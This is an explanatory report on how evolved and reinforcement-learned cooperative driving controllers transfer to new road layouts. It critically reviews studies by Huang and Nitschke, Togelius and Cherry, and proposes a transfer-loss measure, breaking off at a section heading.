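# How cooperative driving behaviours transfer to new road layouts, and why they often fail

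## Cooperative driving policies and what it means to move them to a new road

In cooperative driving, several vehicles adjust to one another so that the group passes safely and quickly. Human drivers do this with the help of lanes, traffic lights and priority rules. Some engineers have proposed roads for automated vehicles only, with none of these aids, where the vehicles would work out between themselves which slows and which goes ahead. People can write the vehicles' rules by hand, as in the Autonomous Intersection Management protocol, which coordinates automated vehicles through junctions without signals. Alternatively, a search or learning algorithm can find the rules. It tries many versions of a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns what a vehicle senses into steering and speed commands, and keeps the versions that drive well in simulation.

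Such an algorithm is trained on one set of roads, and the vehicles will later drive on roads outside that set. This report focuses on differences in road layout, meaning a road's geometry and connections (its curves, widths, arms and merges). Cooperation that works on the training layouts may break down on new ones, and the cause is easy to misidentify.

### Three vehicles on a road without lanes

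Huang and Nitschke, in *Evolutionary Automation of Coordinated Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated three identical vehicles travelling along a track 6 km long and 45 m wide, without lanes or signals. The track has two fixed obstacles, crossing vehicles and oncoming traffic. Five sensors fan out from the front of each vehicle, each with a range of 100 m. Each sensor returns the inverse of the distance to the nearest object, so the reading rises as the object gets closer. A neural network takes the five sensor readings, the vehicle's speed, the angle to the next waypoint and a constant as inputs, and outputs one number for steering and one for accelerating or braking.

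The eight inputs include no map and no messages from other vehicles, and the distance readings do not distinguish obstacles from vehicles. All three vehicles run the same network (researchers call this a homogeneous team), so they behave differently only when their inputs differ. Any cooperation has to come from the vehicles reacting to one another. If one brakes, for example, the distance readings of the vehicle behind it change, and that vehicle's network produces a new command.

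Nobody writes the weights of that network by hand. There are two main ways of finding them.

### Finding a policy by evolution

Neuroevolution finds a network's weights, and sometimes its structure, by selection and mutation in a population. In *Neuro-Evolution Search Methodologies for Collective Self-Driving Vehicles*, Huang (2019) describes an algorithm that starts with a population of candidate networks, lets each one drive, and gives it a fitness score. The algorithm then combines pairs of the better networks, makes small random changes to the offspring, scores them, and replaces weaker members of the population with them. In the three-vehicle case, the population has a hundred networks and the process repeats for a hundred generations. Each network stays fixed while it drives, so improvement happens only between generations.

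Fitness is where the designer states what good driving is. Huang and Nitschke used

F = (1/n) Σ (kᵢ / K) · 0.9^mᵢ

where n is the number of vehicles, kᵢ the number of checkpoints that vehicle i passes, K the number of checkpoints on the track (ten) and mᵢ the number of collisions that vehicle i has. A vehicle that passes eight checkpoints and collides twice earns 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65. Because F is an average over the team, a network that gets one vehicle to the end while the other two stall at the first checkpoint scores only 0.4.

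Their algorithm was NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a network's nodes and connections along with its weights. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen built it around three techniques, each of which addresses a specific problem.

Historical markings address a problem with crossover, the combining of two parent networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden nodes (those between input and output) in a different order, so careless crossover can lose nodes. For example, crossing A, B, C with C, B, A can give C, B, C, which lacks A. NEAT gives each new connection a number, its historical marking, when it first appears, and matches the parents' connections by number before combining them.

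NEAT uses speciation to protect new structures. A new node or connection usually lowers a network's fitness at first because its weights have not had time to adjust, and it would disappear in open competition. NEAT therefore groups networks into species by how many connections they have in common and how much the weights on those connections differ. Members of a species share their fitness, so a new structure competes mostly with similar networks for some generations.

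NEAT's last technique is to start every network without hidden nodes and add nodes and connections over time through mutation. This keeps the number of weights to search small for as long as possible. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* calls this gradual growth complexification. For the three vehicles, the eight inputs and two outputs stayed fixed, and NEAT evolved the nodes and connections between them.

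### Finding a policy by reward

Reinforcement learning improves a single policy by trial and reward. At each time step the vehicle acts and the simulator returns a number, for example a positive one for progress or a negative one for a crash. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that led to a higher total more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn or act in a shared environment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the cooperative version as one in which all agents receive the same joint reward. A vehicle therefore gains nothing by cutting off a neighbour if the group loses time as a result.

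Here too the vehicles often share one policy. This is called parameter sharing, which in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) means that all agents use the same network parameters. Unlike the evolved team above, agents trained this way commonly receive their index number as an extra input, so two vehicles with identical sensor readings can act differently.

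Policies can be trained with more information than they have when driving. A simulator contains the position and speed of every vehicle at every moment, which is useful for learning. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use all of this information during training, but each agent must afterwards act on its own history of observations and actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) includes network parameters, the policies of other agents and a joint estimate of value in what training may use. A common arrangement is a centralised critic, a second network that estimates how well the whole group will do from a given situation. The critic guides the policy updates and is not used during driving. Independent PPO, a simpler method, has no such critic and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

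A fleet could also keep using the shared information while driving, with one central policy that commands every vehicle. This is a different engineering problem because it requires a constant, reliable link to every vehicle.

Evolution and reinforcement learning both produce a fixed function that maps a vehicle's own inputs to its steering and speed, so the same definition of transfer applies to both.

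### A road as a context

The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which describes one environment by its possible situations (states), the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process describes a family of environments, and the context identifies one of them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) requires that the context stay the same within an episode (one run from start to finish) and change only between episodes. A road fits this definition well because it does not change during a drive. It determines where a given steering command takes the vehicle, where vehicles can start, and what their sensors can detect. For example, sensors cannot detect what is on the far side of a hill.

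In symbols, the family is

M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s|c), p(c))

where S is the set of states, A the actions, O the observations, R the reward, T the rule for moving from state to state, and C the set of contexts, here roads. The function φ gives the observation that belongs to a state on a road, p(s|c) is the distribution of starting states on road c, and p(c) is how often each road comes up. Kirk and colleagues wrote the definition for a single agent. It extends to a homogeneous team if the state covers every vehicle, the action is the list of all their commands, and the one policy π supplies each command from what that vehicle senses.

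The expected score of policy π on road c is then

J(π, c) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, c) ]

the average total reward over many runs, with the starting positions and the behaviour of the traffic varying from run to run. A fitness such as F counts as a reward that arrives all at once when the run ends.

The definition leaves open whether the policy receives c as an input. In the three-vehicle case, the policy does not receive c, and the road affects its inputs only by changing distances and angles.

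Zero-shot transfer means using a policy, without further training, on a test road it did not encounter in training. Its weights stay fixed, but a policy with memory may still adjust during a drive by using its earlier observations, which Kirk and colleagues allow.

### Measuring transfer

The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average score on the training roads minus the average score on the test roads:

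G(π) = mean of J(π, c) over training roads − mean of J(π, c) over test roads

The subtraction makes sense only if the scoring rule and the traffic are the same for both scores. During evolution, Huang and Nitschke multiplied a vehicle's score by 0.9 for each collision and let it drive on, but in their tests the simulator stopped a vehicle at its first collision, along with any vehicle it had hit. Part of any difference between the two sets of scores would therefore come from the rule change. In the thesis, Huang corrected for this by rerunning the policies on the training track under the test rule.

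Definitions also vary a little. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the absolute difference between the scores on one training task and one target task. The signed difference is more informative here because a policy can score higher on an easy test road than on the road it was trained on.

That possibility points to the main weakness of the gap. Kirk and colleagues warn that when training and test sets come from different distributions, the test set may simply be harder or easier, and that a policy which acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, not as a replacement for it. The problem is acute for roads, because a narrow track with a blind merge would lower the score of any policy, even one trained on that track, and the whole drop would be counted in G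 as a failure to generalise.

The remedy is a comparison on the test road itself. Train a road-specific policy, π_c, on road c by the same method and with the same budget, and take

L(π, c) = J(π_c, c) − J(π, c)

which one can call the transfer loss. For a single training road c₀ the two measures fit together exactly:

J(π, c₀) − J(π, c) = ( J(π, c₀) − J(π_c, c) ) + L(π, c)

The term in brackets compares two specialist policies, each on the road it was trained for, so it mostly reflects how much harder the new road is. With many training roads, it also includes the performance lost by using one policy for all of them.

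Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on its training road and 0.50 on a test road, a gap of 0.30. If a road-specific policy reaches only 0.55 on the test road, the transfer loss is 0.05, and most of the gap comes from the road being harder. If it reaches 0.78, the transfer loss is 0.28, nearly the whole gap. The gap can also understate the transfer loss. A policy that scores 0.80 on both roads has no gap, but if a road-specific policy would have scored 0.95 on the test road, the transfer loss is 0.15.

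Measuring the transfer loss L requires a full training run for each test road, and preferably several, since results vary between runs. Training may also produce a road-specific policy that is well short of the best possible. Cho and colleagues point out that training separately on each task is unreliable enough that borrowed policies could beat it, and L is negative when they do. A negative value is more informative about the road-specific policy than about the transferred one. L also depends on the scale of the reward, so losses under different scoring rules cannot be compared. For this reason, *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses a ratio to the optimal value instead of a difference, though nobody knows the optimal value for a real driving task.

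### Changes that are not changes of layout

A new place usually differs in more than its road layout. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) studied speed control that lowers emissions at junctions with traffic lights, and identified 33 factors that influence the outcome. Some describe the shape of the junction, and others the type and age of the vehicles, the weather or the season. Even with only two values for each factor, there are more than eight billion combinations. Moving a policy from one town to another changes many factors at once, so a drop in score does not show which of them caused it.

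Three of these other changes come up often enough in driving experiments to need separating from layout.

Traffic density is the number of vehicles for the space available. Doubling the traffic at a junction changes the task even though the layout stays the same. Holding density constant across layouts is complicated. Three vehicles that might never come near each other on a wide straight road must do so at a merge. An experimenter can fix the number of vehicles, the number per kilometre or the rate at which they enter, and these give different comparisons on roads of different lengths and shapes.

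Other drivers' behaviour can change even when the road stays the same. In a homogeneous team, every vehicle reacts as its neighbours would, and a policy can come to depend on that. Adding a human driver or another company's vehicle changes those reactions. Kirk and colleagues leave new team-mates out of their survey. They grant that the other agents could be treated as part of the environment's dynamics, but note that researchers use quite different methods for that problem.

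Vehicle dynamics covers how the vehicle responds to a command, which depends on its mass, brakes and grip. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) treats physical properties such as friction and mass as contexts. These properties can change while the layout stays the same, as when a road ices over.

All of these fit into the context c of the formal model, or into the state, so "generalisation to new contexts" can refer to any of them. A claim about layouts needs an experiment that changes only the layout. Obstacles are a borderline case, because a barrier in the middle of the road leaves less room to drive although the road itself is the same. An experiment that adds obstacles to its test roads should therefore also report scores without them.

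### Alone and together

When only the layout has changed and the transfer loss is large, two different kinds of failure can be responsible. In a road-following failure, a vehicle leaves the road or hits a fixed object even when it drives alone. In a coordination failure, vehicles that can each follow the road collide, block one another or deadlock when they drive on it together. Both kinds can produce the same average group score, but they need different repairs. For example, more practice on curves will not help two vehicles that both wait at a merge.

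Single-vehicle runs separate the two. The experimenter puts one vehicle on the test road with the same policy, the same starting area and the same scoring rule, and then repeats the run with the group. Huang and Nitschke's design allows this comparison, since they tested each policy with one, three and five vehicles. The training road needs the same pair of runs. A policy that evolved in a group of three has never driven alone, and an empty road may itself be unfamiliar to it. Invented scores again, per vehicle:

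| | Alone | Three together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training road | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Test road, coordination failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Test road, road-following failure | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The group scores 0.40 on both test roads. In the middle row, a lone vehicle does nearly as well as it did on the original road, but the presence of other vehicles lowers the score far more than it did there. In the bottom row, the vehicle fails even when alone. The small difference between the lone and group scores in that row is not evidence of good coordination, because vehicles that drop out halfway never reach the places where they would have had to give way. Poor road-following can hide poor coordination, so road-following has to be fixed before coordination can be measured.

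The method works only if the lone vehicle is really alone. Huang and Nitschke kept moving obstacles in their tests to represent other vehicles and pedestrians, so a crash in one of their single-vehicle runs could be a failure to deal with traffic. Settling that requires a record of what each vehicle hit, not just a score. The record also helps with mixed cases, such as a vehicle that swerves to avoid a neighbour and ends up off the road. If the same vehicle gets round the same bend without trouble when alone, the failure is one of coordination, even though the crash looks like bad steering.

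## Controllers evolved on one track and tested on three others

The three-vehicle simulation comes from the University of Cape Town. In *Evolving Collective Driving Behaviors* (2017), Huang and Nitschke evolved cooperative driving by selecting networks on fitness score alone. Huang's 2019 master's thesis added two other selection methods and tested the resulting policies (controllers, in the thesis) on tracks not used to evolve them. A full conference paper followed in 2020, and *Automating Coordinated Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Huang and Nitschke, 2020) summarised the results in two pages.

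This is early work on a small scale. Most of the earlier research Huang surveyed concerned single vehicles driving alone, and the evolved behaviour rarely worked outside the environment it came from. In the thesis, Huang tested which selection method produces policies that cope with new roads. Huang expected a mixture of two methods to do best, but it did worst.

### Selecting by score, by difference, or by both

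Objective search keeps the networks with the highest fitness F, where each collision takes a tenth off a vehicle's share of the checkpoints. Huang tried harsher penalties in preliminary runs, but evolution slowed or stalled.

Because the collision penalty is mild, a network that hits things and keeps going scores higher, over most of the track, than one that stops safely a checkpoint earlier. If a vehicle would otherwise have passed k checkpoints and a collision gets it one further, its score changes from k to 0.9(k + 1), in tenths, which is a gain for every k below nine.

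Selection by score can also lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to a solution in reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart doesn't work and escape begins with pushing them together. On a road, a network that brakes for crossing traffic might at first pass fewer checkpoints than one that does not brake, and selection by score could discard it before later generations refine its braking.

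The alternative they proposed is novelty search, which ignores the score and keeps networks that behave differently from earlier ones. In their maze and two-legged walking tasks it found better solutions than objective search did. A network's novelty is its average distance from the networks that behave most like it:

N(x) = (1/q) Σ dist(x, μⱼ)

where μ₁ to μ_q are its q nearest neighbours, taken from the current population and from an archive of past novel networks. Huang set q to 15 and added the 15 most novel networks of each generation to the archive, which had no size limit.

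Measuring the distance between behaviours requires describing them numerically. Huang compared three descriptions on an easier version of the training track: the vehicles' speeds, their speeds together with the distances between them, and their locations. The three did not differ significantly, and Huang chose speed because it had the highest mean fitness. The simulator recorded each vehicle's speed a hundred times per run, which gives a list of 300 numbers for a team of three, and dist is the straight-line distance between two such lists. This description leaves out where the vehicles go, so two teams that pass an obstacle on opposite sides at the same speeds count as identical. It also counts a team as novel if it drives slowly but varies its speed in an unusual pattern.

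Hybrid search adds the two measures together:

H(x) = 0.5 · F′(x) + 0.5 · N′(x)

Here F′ and N′ are fitness and novelty, rescaled so that the lowest value in the current population becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This rescaling gives novelty a lot of influence. If the fittest network in a generation is also the least novel, it scores 0.5, and the most novel network scores at least that much even if it drives worst. Huang used equal weights because earlier pole-balancing experiments had shown that unequal weights pull the results towards one method, and nobody could know in advance which to favour. Those experiments, and others in which a mixture beat both pure methods, were the reason for expecting hybrid search to transfer best.

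### The tracks and the tests

Huang ran each of the three methods twenty times on the training track, then tested the best driver from each run, sixty in all. The best driver was the one with the highest task performance, regardless of how the method selected drivers. The simulated car had the body of a BMW M3, a top speed of 120 km/h and a maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. Its network had no loops and therefore no memory, so once an obstacle left the view of the five forward sensors, it no longer affected the car's behaviour.

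The test tracks differed from the training track in several ways at once:

| Track | Length | Width | Obstacles (easy / medium / hard) | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 6.0 km | 45 m | 2 | no |
| 2 | 5.6 km | 40 m | 3 / 4 / 9 | yes |
| 3 | 5.2 km | 40 m | 3 / 9 / 17 | no |
| 4 | 6.4 km | 40 m | 0 / 7 / 16 | yes |

Track 4 also has three starting areas at different heights, and the groups that start there all meet in a central lane. Every track has ten evenly spaced checkpoints.

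Each champion drove every version of the three new tracks with one, three and five vehicles, and drove the training track again. With twenty repetitions of each combination, this came to 36,000 test runs.

### On the training track

Hybrid search learned the training track fastest. After twenty generations its best networks had an average fitness of about 0.75, against 0.43 for objective search and 0.46 for novelty search. It reached 0.80 by about generation 30, while the other two only came close to that near generation 100. By the end, roughly a fifth of the hybrid population scored 0.70 or more, against under 5% of either other population. Huang and Nitschke attribute this to novelty spreading the search widely and fitness then focusing it on the good regions found.

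Huang and Nitschke report two sets of final figures that look inconsistent. They give an "average maximum fitness" of 0.99 for hybrid search, 0.77 for objective search and 0.73 for novelty search, which is the fitness of the best network in each run, averaged over the twenty runs. They also write that all three methods achieved "just above 60%" of optimal performance, which they describe as average fitness over the runs. This cannot be the average of whole populations, since 80% of the networks under novelty search scored between 0 and 0.3. The wording in the thesis is "above 60%", which most likely means that the best networks from all three methods exceeded that level.

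The 0.99 should also be treated with some caution, because it may be closer to a typical or best result than to a mean. Huang counted the champions that reached at least 0.80 and found 19 for hybrid search, 9 for objective search and 3 for novelty search. Since one of the twenty hybrid champions fell short of 0.80, their mean would be below 0.99 even if the other nineteen had driven perfectly, and it could round to 0.99 only if nearly all of them had. Either way, hybrid search was clearly ahead, and its difference from each of the others was statistically significant, while objective and novelty search did not differ significantly.

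Luck also affects these scores. How much depends on how many times each network drove per generation, and the accounts conflict on this. Both 2020 papers describe six trials per generation with random starting positions, and the longer one says that the score was their average. In the thesis, Huang states that each network drove only once per generation, and lists this as a limitation because the simulated physics involves chance. If a hundred equally good networks had normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.10 from run to run, the best of a hundred single runs would be about 0.25 above the networks' true level on average. Averaging six runs per network would reduce that excess to about 0.10. A champion chosen on one lucky run will tend to score lower the next time it drives, even on the same road.

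### On the new tracks

All sixty champions did badly on the new tracks, and the methods ranked in a different order than on the original track. Averaged over tracks, obstacle levels and group sizes, objective search scored 0.29, novelty search 0.24 and hybrid search 0.20. All three pairwise differences were significant.

None of the three methods produced a policy that was reliable on a new track. The simulator stopped each vehicle at its first collision in these tests, so the number of checkpoints passed reflects how far the vehicle drove before crashing. The average vehicle passed 2.9 of the ten checkpoints with an objective-search policy, the best of the three, and 2.0 with a hybrid policy, the worst. Checkpoints were 500 to 650 metres apart, so the difference was about half a kilometre.

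In Huang's breakdown by number of vehicles, novelty search did best with one vehicle, and objective search did best with three or five. (The longer paper reports objective search ahead "for all vehicle group sizes", which agrees with the thesis only if the phrase refers to the combined average.) The difference between group sizes could arise because fitness includes a penalty for hitting a team-mate, whereas novelty search selects for unusual speeds and doesn't penalise collisions. A policy chosen by novelty might therefore follow a road well enough but fail to coordinate with other vehicles.

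Two features of the tests weaken that interpretation. When one vehicle hit another, the simulator stopped both, so a single mistake in a group could end two drives. Also, vehicles in the single-vehicle tests were not always alone on the track. There were moving obstacles, and track 4 has three starting areas. If Huang placed one vehicle in each area, three vehicles converged on the central lane in the one-vehicle condition and fifteen in the five-vehicle condition.

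Objective search did best on tracks 2 and 4 at every obstacle level. On track 3, it did not differ significantly from novelty search at any level, or from hybrid search on the easiest version. Tracks 2 and 4 have hills, while track 3 and the training road do not, so the advantage of objective search comes from the two hilly tracks. It may have produced policies that cope better when a rise in the road blocks or changes the sensor readings, which is a narrower ability than driving well on new layouts in general.

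Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Huang ran thirty comparisons by track, three for each of ten track versions, and 26 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce one or two. The small number of tracks is a more serious limitation. Repeating a drive twenty times gives a better estimate of how a policy does on that track, but three new tracks are still little evidence of how it would do on a fourth.

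### Were the hybrid networks too simple?

Huang and Nitschke attribute the hybrid policies' poor transfer to the simplicity of their networks. The fittest hybrid networks had no hidden nodes, only direct connections from inputs to outputs, while the fittest networks from the other two methods had more nodes and connections. In the short paper, they argue that a simple network was enough for the one training track, but that the new tracks required behaviour that the other networks' extra structure supplied.

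One possible explanation is that, in a network without hidden nodes, each output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, so a rise in one sensor reading always pushes the steering in the same direction. With an object straight ahead, a car might need to swerve left on one bend and right on another, but a fixed weight on the middle sensor can push only one way. Evolution could select the direction that suits the training track. With a hidden node, the effect of one reading can depend on another.

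The evidence in the thesis is much weaker than the explanation suggests:

| Search method | Champions at 0.80 or more in training | Mean connections | Mean score on new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 9 of 20 | 11.25 | 0.29 |
| Novelty | 3 of 20 | 8.55 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | 19 of 20 | 7.5 | 0.20 |

The methods rank in the same order for connections and for transfer, as the explanation predicts, but three methods would match a predicted order by chance one time in six. Only objective and novelty search differed significantly in network size, so the hybrid networks were not significantly smaller than those of either other method. The networks also have few connections. Eight inputs and two outputs allow sixteen direct connections, so a network with the average number of connections under any of the methods could link inputs directly to outputs, without hidden nodes.

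The networks Huang drew for comparison show a clearer contrast, but the selection method favours that result. The thesis shows three champions per method, picked for high performance and low complexity from those that reached 0.80. Hybrid search had nineteen such champions and novelty search had exactly three. Even if both methods produced the same range of sizes, the simplest three of hybrid search's nineteen would usually be simpler than novelty search's only three.

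Huang concluded in the thesis that further research was needed to determine whether complexity was the cause. The 2020 papers leave out that reservation, and the longer one describes the difference in complexity as consistent across methods and runs. The sixty champions already evolved would have allowed a direct test. If complexity is the cause, champions with more hidden nodes should transfer better than those with fewer within each method. If they do not, the difference between methods has some other source.

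Huang and Nitschke cite an earlier study from the same department in support. In *Evolutionary Policy Transfer and Search Methods for Boosting Behavior Quality*, Nitschke and Didi (2017) evolved teams for keep-away, a simulated football task in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. They moved the evolved behaviour to increasingly difficult versions of the task and found that hybrid search did best there, with structurally simple networks. This result fits poorly with the claim that simple networks from hybrid search transfer badly, but it does not refute it. Nitschke and Didi let the networks evolve further on each new version, so a simple network needed only to be a good starting point, whereas the champions in the driving study had to work on the new tracks without further evolution.

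Huang also suggests that hybrid search may have specialised too closely in the training track. Its best networks had largely mastered that track by generation 30, but selection continued on it for another seventy generations. Any habit that prevented a collision at one of the two fixed obstacles would have spread, whether or not it was useful elsewhere. Specialisation and simplicity could occur together, since a network may lose connections it doesn't need on the training track. Comparing hybrid networks of the same size from generations 30 and 100 would help separate the two explanations, because the earlier networks should do better on new tracks if specialisation is responsible. Neither the thesis nor the papers report that comparison.

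### What the change of scoring rule does

Test scores were lower than training scores by 0.48 for objective search, 0.49 for novelty search and 0.79 for hybrid search. These differences are not generalisation gaps, because a vehicle's first collision ended its drive in testing but not in training.

An example on a single road shows how much that can matter. Three cars pass 10, 8 and 5 of the 10 checkpoints and have 0, 2 and 1 collisions. Under the training rule their score is

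(1.0 + 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.70

Now apply the test rule to the same drive. If the second car has its first collision after 3 checkpoints and the third car after 4, both stop there, and the score is

(1.0 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.57

The score has dropped by 0.13 although the road and the driving are the same. The drop is larger when cars hit each other. Suppose the second car's first collision was with the first car, when both had passed 3 checkpoints. The training rule takes a tenth off the first car's score as well, so the team scores 0.67. The test rule stops both cars, so the team scores 0.33.

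Evolution under the milder rule also shapes the policies. Under the fitness function, a network could raise its score by colliding if that gained it one more checkpoint. A policy that did this would do badly on any road under a rule that allows no collisions. Huang and Nitschke had a sound reason for the stricter rule, since real vehicles ought to avoid every collision, but they did not select the policies for that standard.

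When the champions drove the training track again under the test rule, hybrid search still did best, significantly ahead of both other methods. It came last on nearly all versions of the new tracks, with the same sixty policies, scoring rule and group sizes, so the scoring rule cannot explain the reversal. High performance on the training track was therefore a poor guide to which method would transfer, at least with one training road, one description of behaviour and one weighting of fitness against novelty. Huang proposes varying all three in later work.

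The time limit also rose from 45 in training to 100 in testing, but the effect is unclear because the units are uncertain. The tables give both limits in seconds, yet a car at the simulator's top speed of 120 km/h would cover only 1.5 km in 45 seconds, a quarter of the training track, and some networks completed nearly all of it. The text gives the 45 as a number of simulation iterations, and one passage of the longer paper gives 100 iterations as the end of a training trial. A longer limit should, if anything, help the vehicles in testing. But if the limit really was 100 seconds, no vehicle could have got much beyond six checkpoints on any of the test tracks, and even flawless driving would have scored well below 1.

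### A harder road or a failure to transfer

Scoring rule aside, the new tracks differed from the training track in more than layout. They were five metres narrower, and most versions had more obstacles, up to 17 instead of 2. The exception, the easiest version of track 4, had no obstacles placed on it. Objective search still did best there and hybrid search worst, so the reversal does not depend on extra obstacles. However, that version also has hills, a merge and a narrower road, and the results cannot separate their effects.

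The merge may matter most for cooperation. Huang lists road width among the limitations, since every track was at least 15 vehicles wide. On a training road that broad, three cars could often avoid one another just by keeping apart. The crossing and oncoming traffic forced them to react to other vehicles, but the training track, as described, did not require three team-mates to settle an order and pass through one after another. If track 4 required that, its vehicles needed a skill they had hardly practised in training.

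The sensors add to the difficulty because they do not distinguish cars from walls. The two call for different responses, since only a car may give way. The network had no memory, so it could not distinguish them by how their distance changed over time. Responding the same way to every nearby object might be adequate on a wide road with two obstacles but cause problems where vehicles and obstacles are crowded together.

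Problems of this kind would limit any policy that drives with these sensors, including one evolved on the test track itself. Huang made the roads so wide because evolution failed on narrower ones, where the sensors detected something almost all the time. Some roads were evidently too hard for these networks even when trained on them. A 40-metre track with seventeen obstacles, or a merge behind a hill, might have been almost too hard as well.

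The study evolved no controllers on the test tracks, so it can't show how close the transferred controllers come to road-specific ones. The published scores are compatible with objective search reaching only 0.35 if evolved on the test tracks and scored by the test rule, which would make its transfer loss small, or 0.80, which would make it large. Sixty more runs, in addition to the 120 the thesis already used, would have supplied the comparison for objective search at one obstacle level, with twenty runs on each of the three test tracks.

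## Evolved controllers at intersections, and the effect of training on more than one

An older and simpler experiment had already compared transferred controllers with controllers evolved on the test road. In *Evolving robust and specialized car racing skills*, Togelius and Lucas (2006) evolved neural networks to race a simulated radio-controlled car around several tracks with no other cars present. Togelius's doctoral thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation* (2007), gives the results for each track.

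### One car on eight tracks

The network's inputs were six wall sensors, the car's speed, the direction of the next waypoint and a constant. A controller's score was the number of laps it completed in 700 time steps, and Togelius called a controller proficient if it scored at least 1.5. Tracks 1 to 6 were three layouts, each driven in both directions, and tracks 7 and 8 were separate, harder layouts.

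Evolution ran ten times on each track, for 200 generations. On tracks 1 to 6, between two and nine of the ten runs produced a proficient controller. On tracks 7 and 8, none did. Togelius then took one controller per track and drove it 50 times on every track. For the first six, the mean scores in laps were:

| Controller evolved on | Own track | Mean of the other five | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
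| Track 1 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 1.45 |
| Track 2 | 1.13 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Track 3 | 2.10 | 0.66 | 1.45 |
| Track 4 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Track 5 | 2.37 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Track 6 | 2.34 | 0.84 | 1.39 |

None of the thirty transfers reached 1.5 laps. The controller with the best score on its own track, number 5, did worst on the other tracks. It completed a tenth of a lap on track 6, which is the same layout driven in the opposite direction.

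On average, the controllers drove 1.79 laps on their own track and 0.51 on the others. Every track serves equally often as training road and as test road, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and the average generalisation gap and the average transfer loss are both 1.28 laps. The two measures can differ a lot for a single pair of tracks. Controller 1 did better on track 3 than on its own track, so its gap there is negative, but it was still 0.65 laps behind the controller evolved on track 3. Controller 6 beat controller 1 on track 1, which mostly shows how poor controller 1 was.

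Two details of the set-up affected these numbers. First, because of a programming error, the waypoint sensor could not tell a waypoint ahead from one behind, so a car could turn round and drive the wrong way. Togelius later repeated some of the experiments with a working sensor and found the same pattern with somewhat better scores. Second, the wall sensors had fixed angles and ranges. When evolution could adjust those too, four of the thirty transfers passed 1.5 laps, but three of the four were to track 4, the easiest track to evolve a controller for.

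### Adding tracks one at a time

The obvious remedy is to train on several tracks. When Togelius evolved controllers on all six at once, no controller averaged more than one lap. He had more success starting with track 5 and adding another track whenever the best controller averaged 1.5 laps over the tracks so far, though some of these runs also failed. One successful run added its sixth track at generation 536, and its final controller averaged about 2.0 laps over the six, slightly more than the six specialists had managed on their own tracks.

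That score does not measure transfer, because by then all six tracks, which were three layouts driven in both directions, had been used in training. On a fourth layout that was new to it, the controller completed only 0.40 of a lap on track 7 and 0.16 on track 8.

Togelius evolved the general controller a little further, with adjustable sensors, and used the result as the starting point for new runs on single tracks. This version completed only 0.22 laps on track 7. After 200 generations on that track, all ten runs had produced a proficient controller, with an average of 1.90 laps, compared with 0.46 for ten runs that started from scratch. A controller that fails at zero-shot transfer can therefore still be a much better starting point than an untrained network.

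In these results, transfer loss depends heavily on which road-specific controller is used for comparison. On track 7, the general controller's loss is 0.24 laps against the controllers evolved from scratch and 1.68 against the later specialists. Togelius averaged 1.83 laps on the track with a keyboard, so it was drivable, although the first comparison alone would suggest that it was too hard.

In the repeat with the working sensor, Togelius evolved networks on track 5 and then added tracks over 50 further generations. All ten runs added the eighth track, which they could do only after averaging 1.5 laps over the first seven. This is good evidence that one small network can learn to drive many layouts, but it left no track to test transfer on.

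### From tracks to intersections

At an intersection, vehicles have to settle which goes first as well as follow the road. Parker and Nitschke (2017) used NEAT to evolve controllers for 48 vehicles on ten road networks, and compared them with a central system through which vehicles reserve their passage. They evaluated each controller only on the network where it evolved, so their results correspond to the "own track" column in the table above. Good results on ten networks show that the method can find controllers for many different layouts, but not whether a controller evolved on one layout would work on another.

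*Distributed Autonomous Intersection Management with Neuro-Evolution* (Cherry, 2021), a master's thesis from the same university, added the missing test. Cars in its simulator follow preset paths through the intersection. Where paths cross, a neural network sets the car's speed and can steer it slightly off its path. Elsewhere, a simple rule matches the car's speed to that of the car in front. The network takes its inputs from fourteen range sensors placed all round the car, so these cars can detect others beside and behind them, unlike the three vehicles on the wide road.

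Because each car is given its path, it can hardly leave the road, so a bad score almost always comes from a failure to coordinate. The exception is hitting pedestrians, who cross at constant speed and never stop.

Cherry compared every controller with a baseline that drives at full speed and never swerves, and adjusted the traffic at each intersection until the baseline averaged 5 (easy), 10 (medium) or 15 (hard) collisions per trial. A controller's score is its collisions divided by the baseline's, so lower is better, and 0.5 at the hard level means an average of 7.5 collisions per trial. This puts different layouts on a common scale, although an intersection with few conflicts needs more traffic to reach the same level.

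A controller needs more than caution to score well. If cars move too slowly through the intersection, the queue behind them eventually reaches the points where new cars enter the simulation, and each car that enters on top of another counts as a collision. A badly timed controller can therefore score worse than one that never brakes.

### Twenty-seven training regimes

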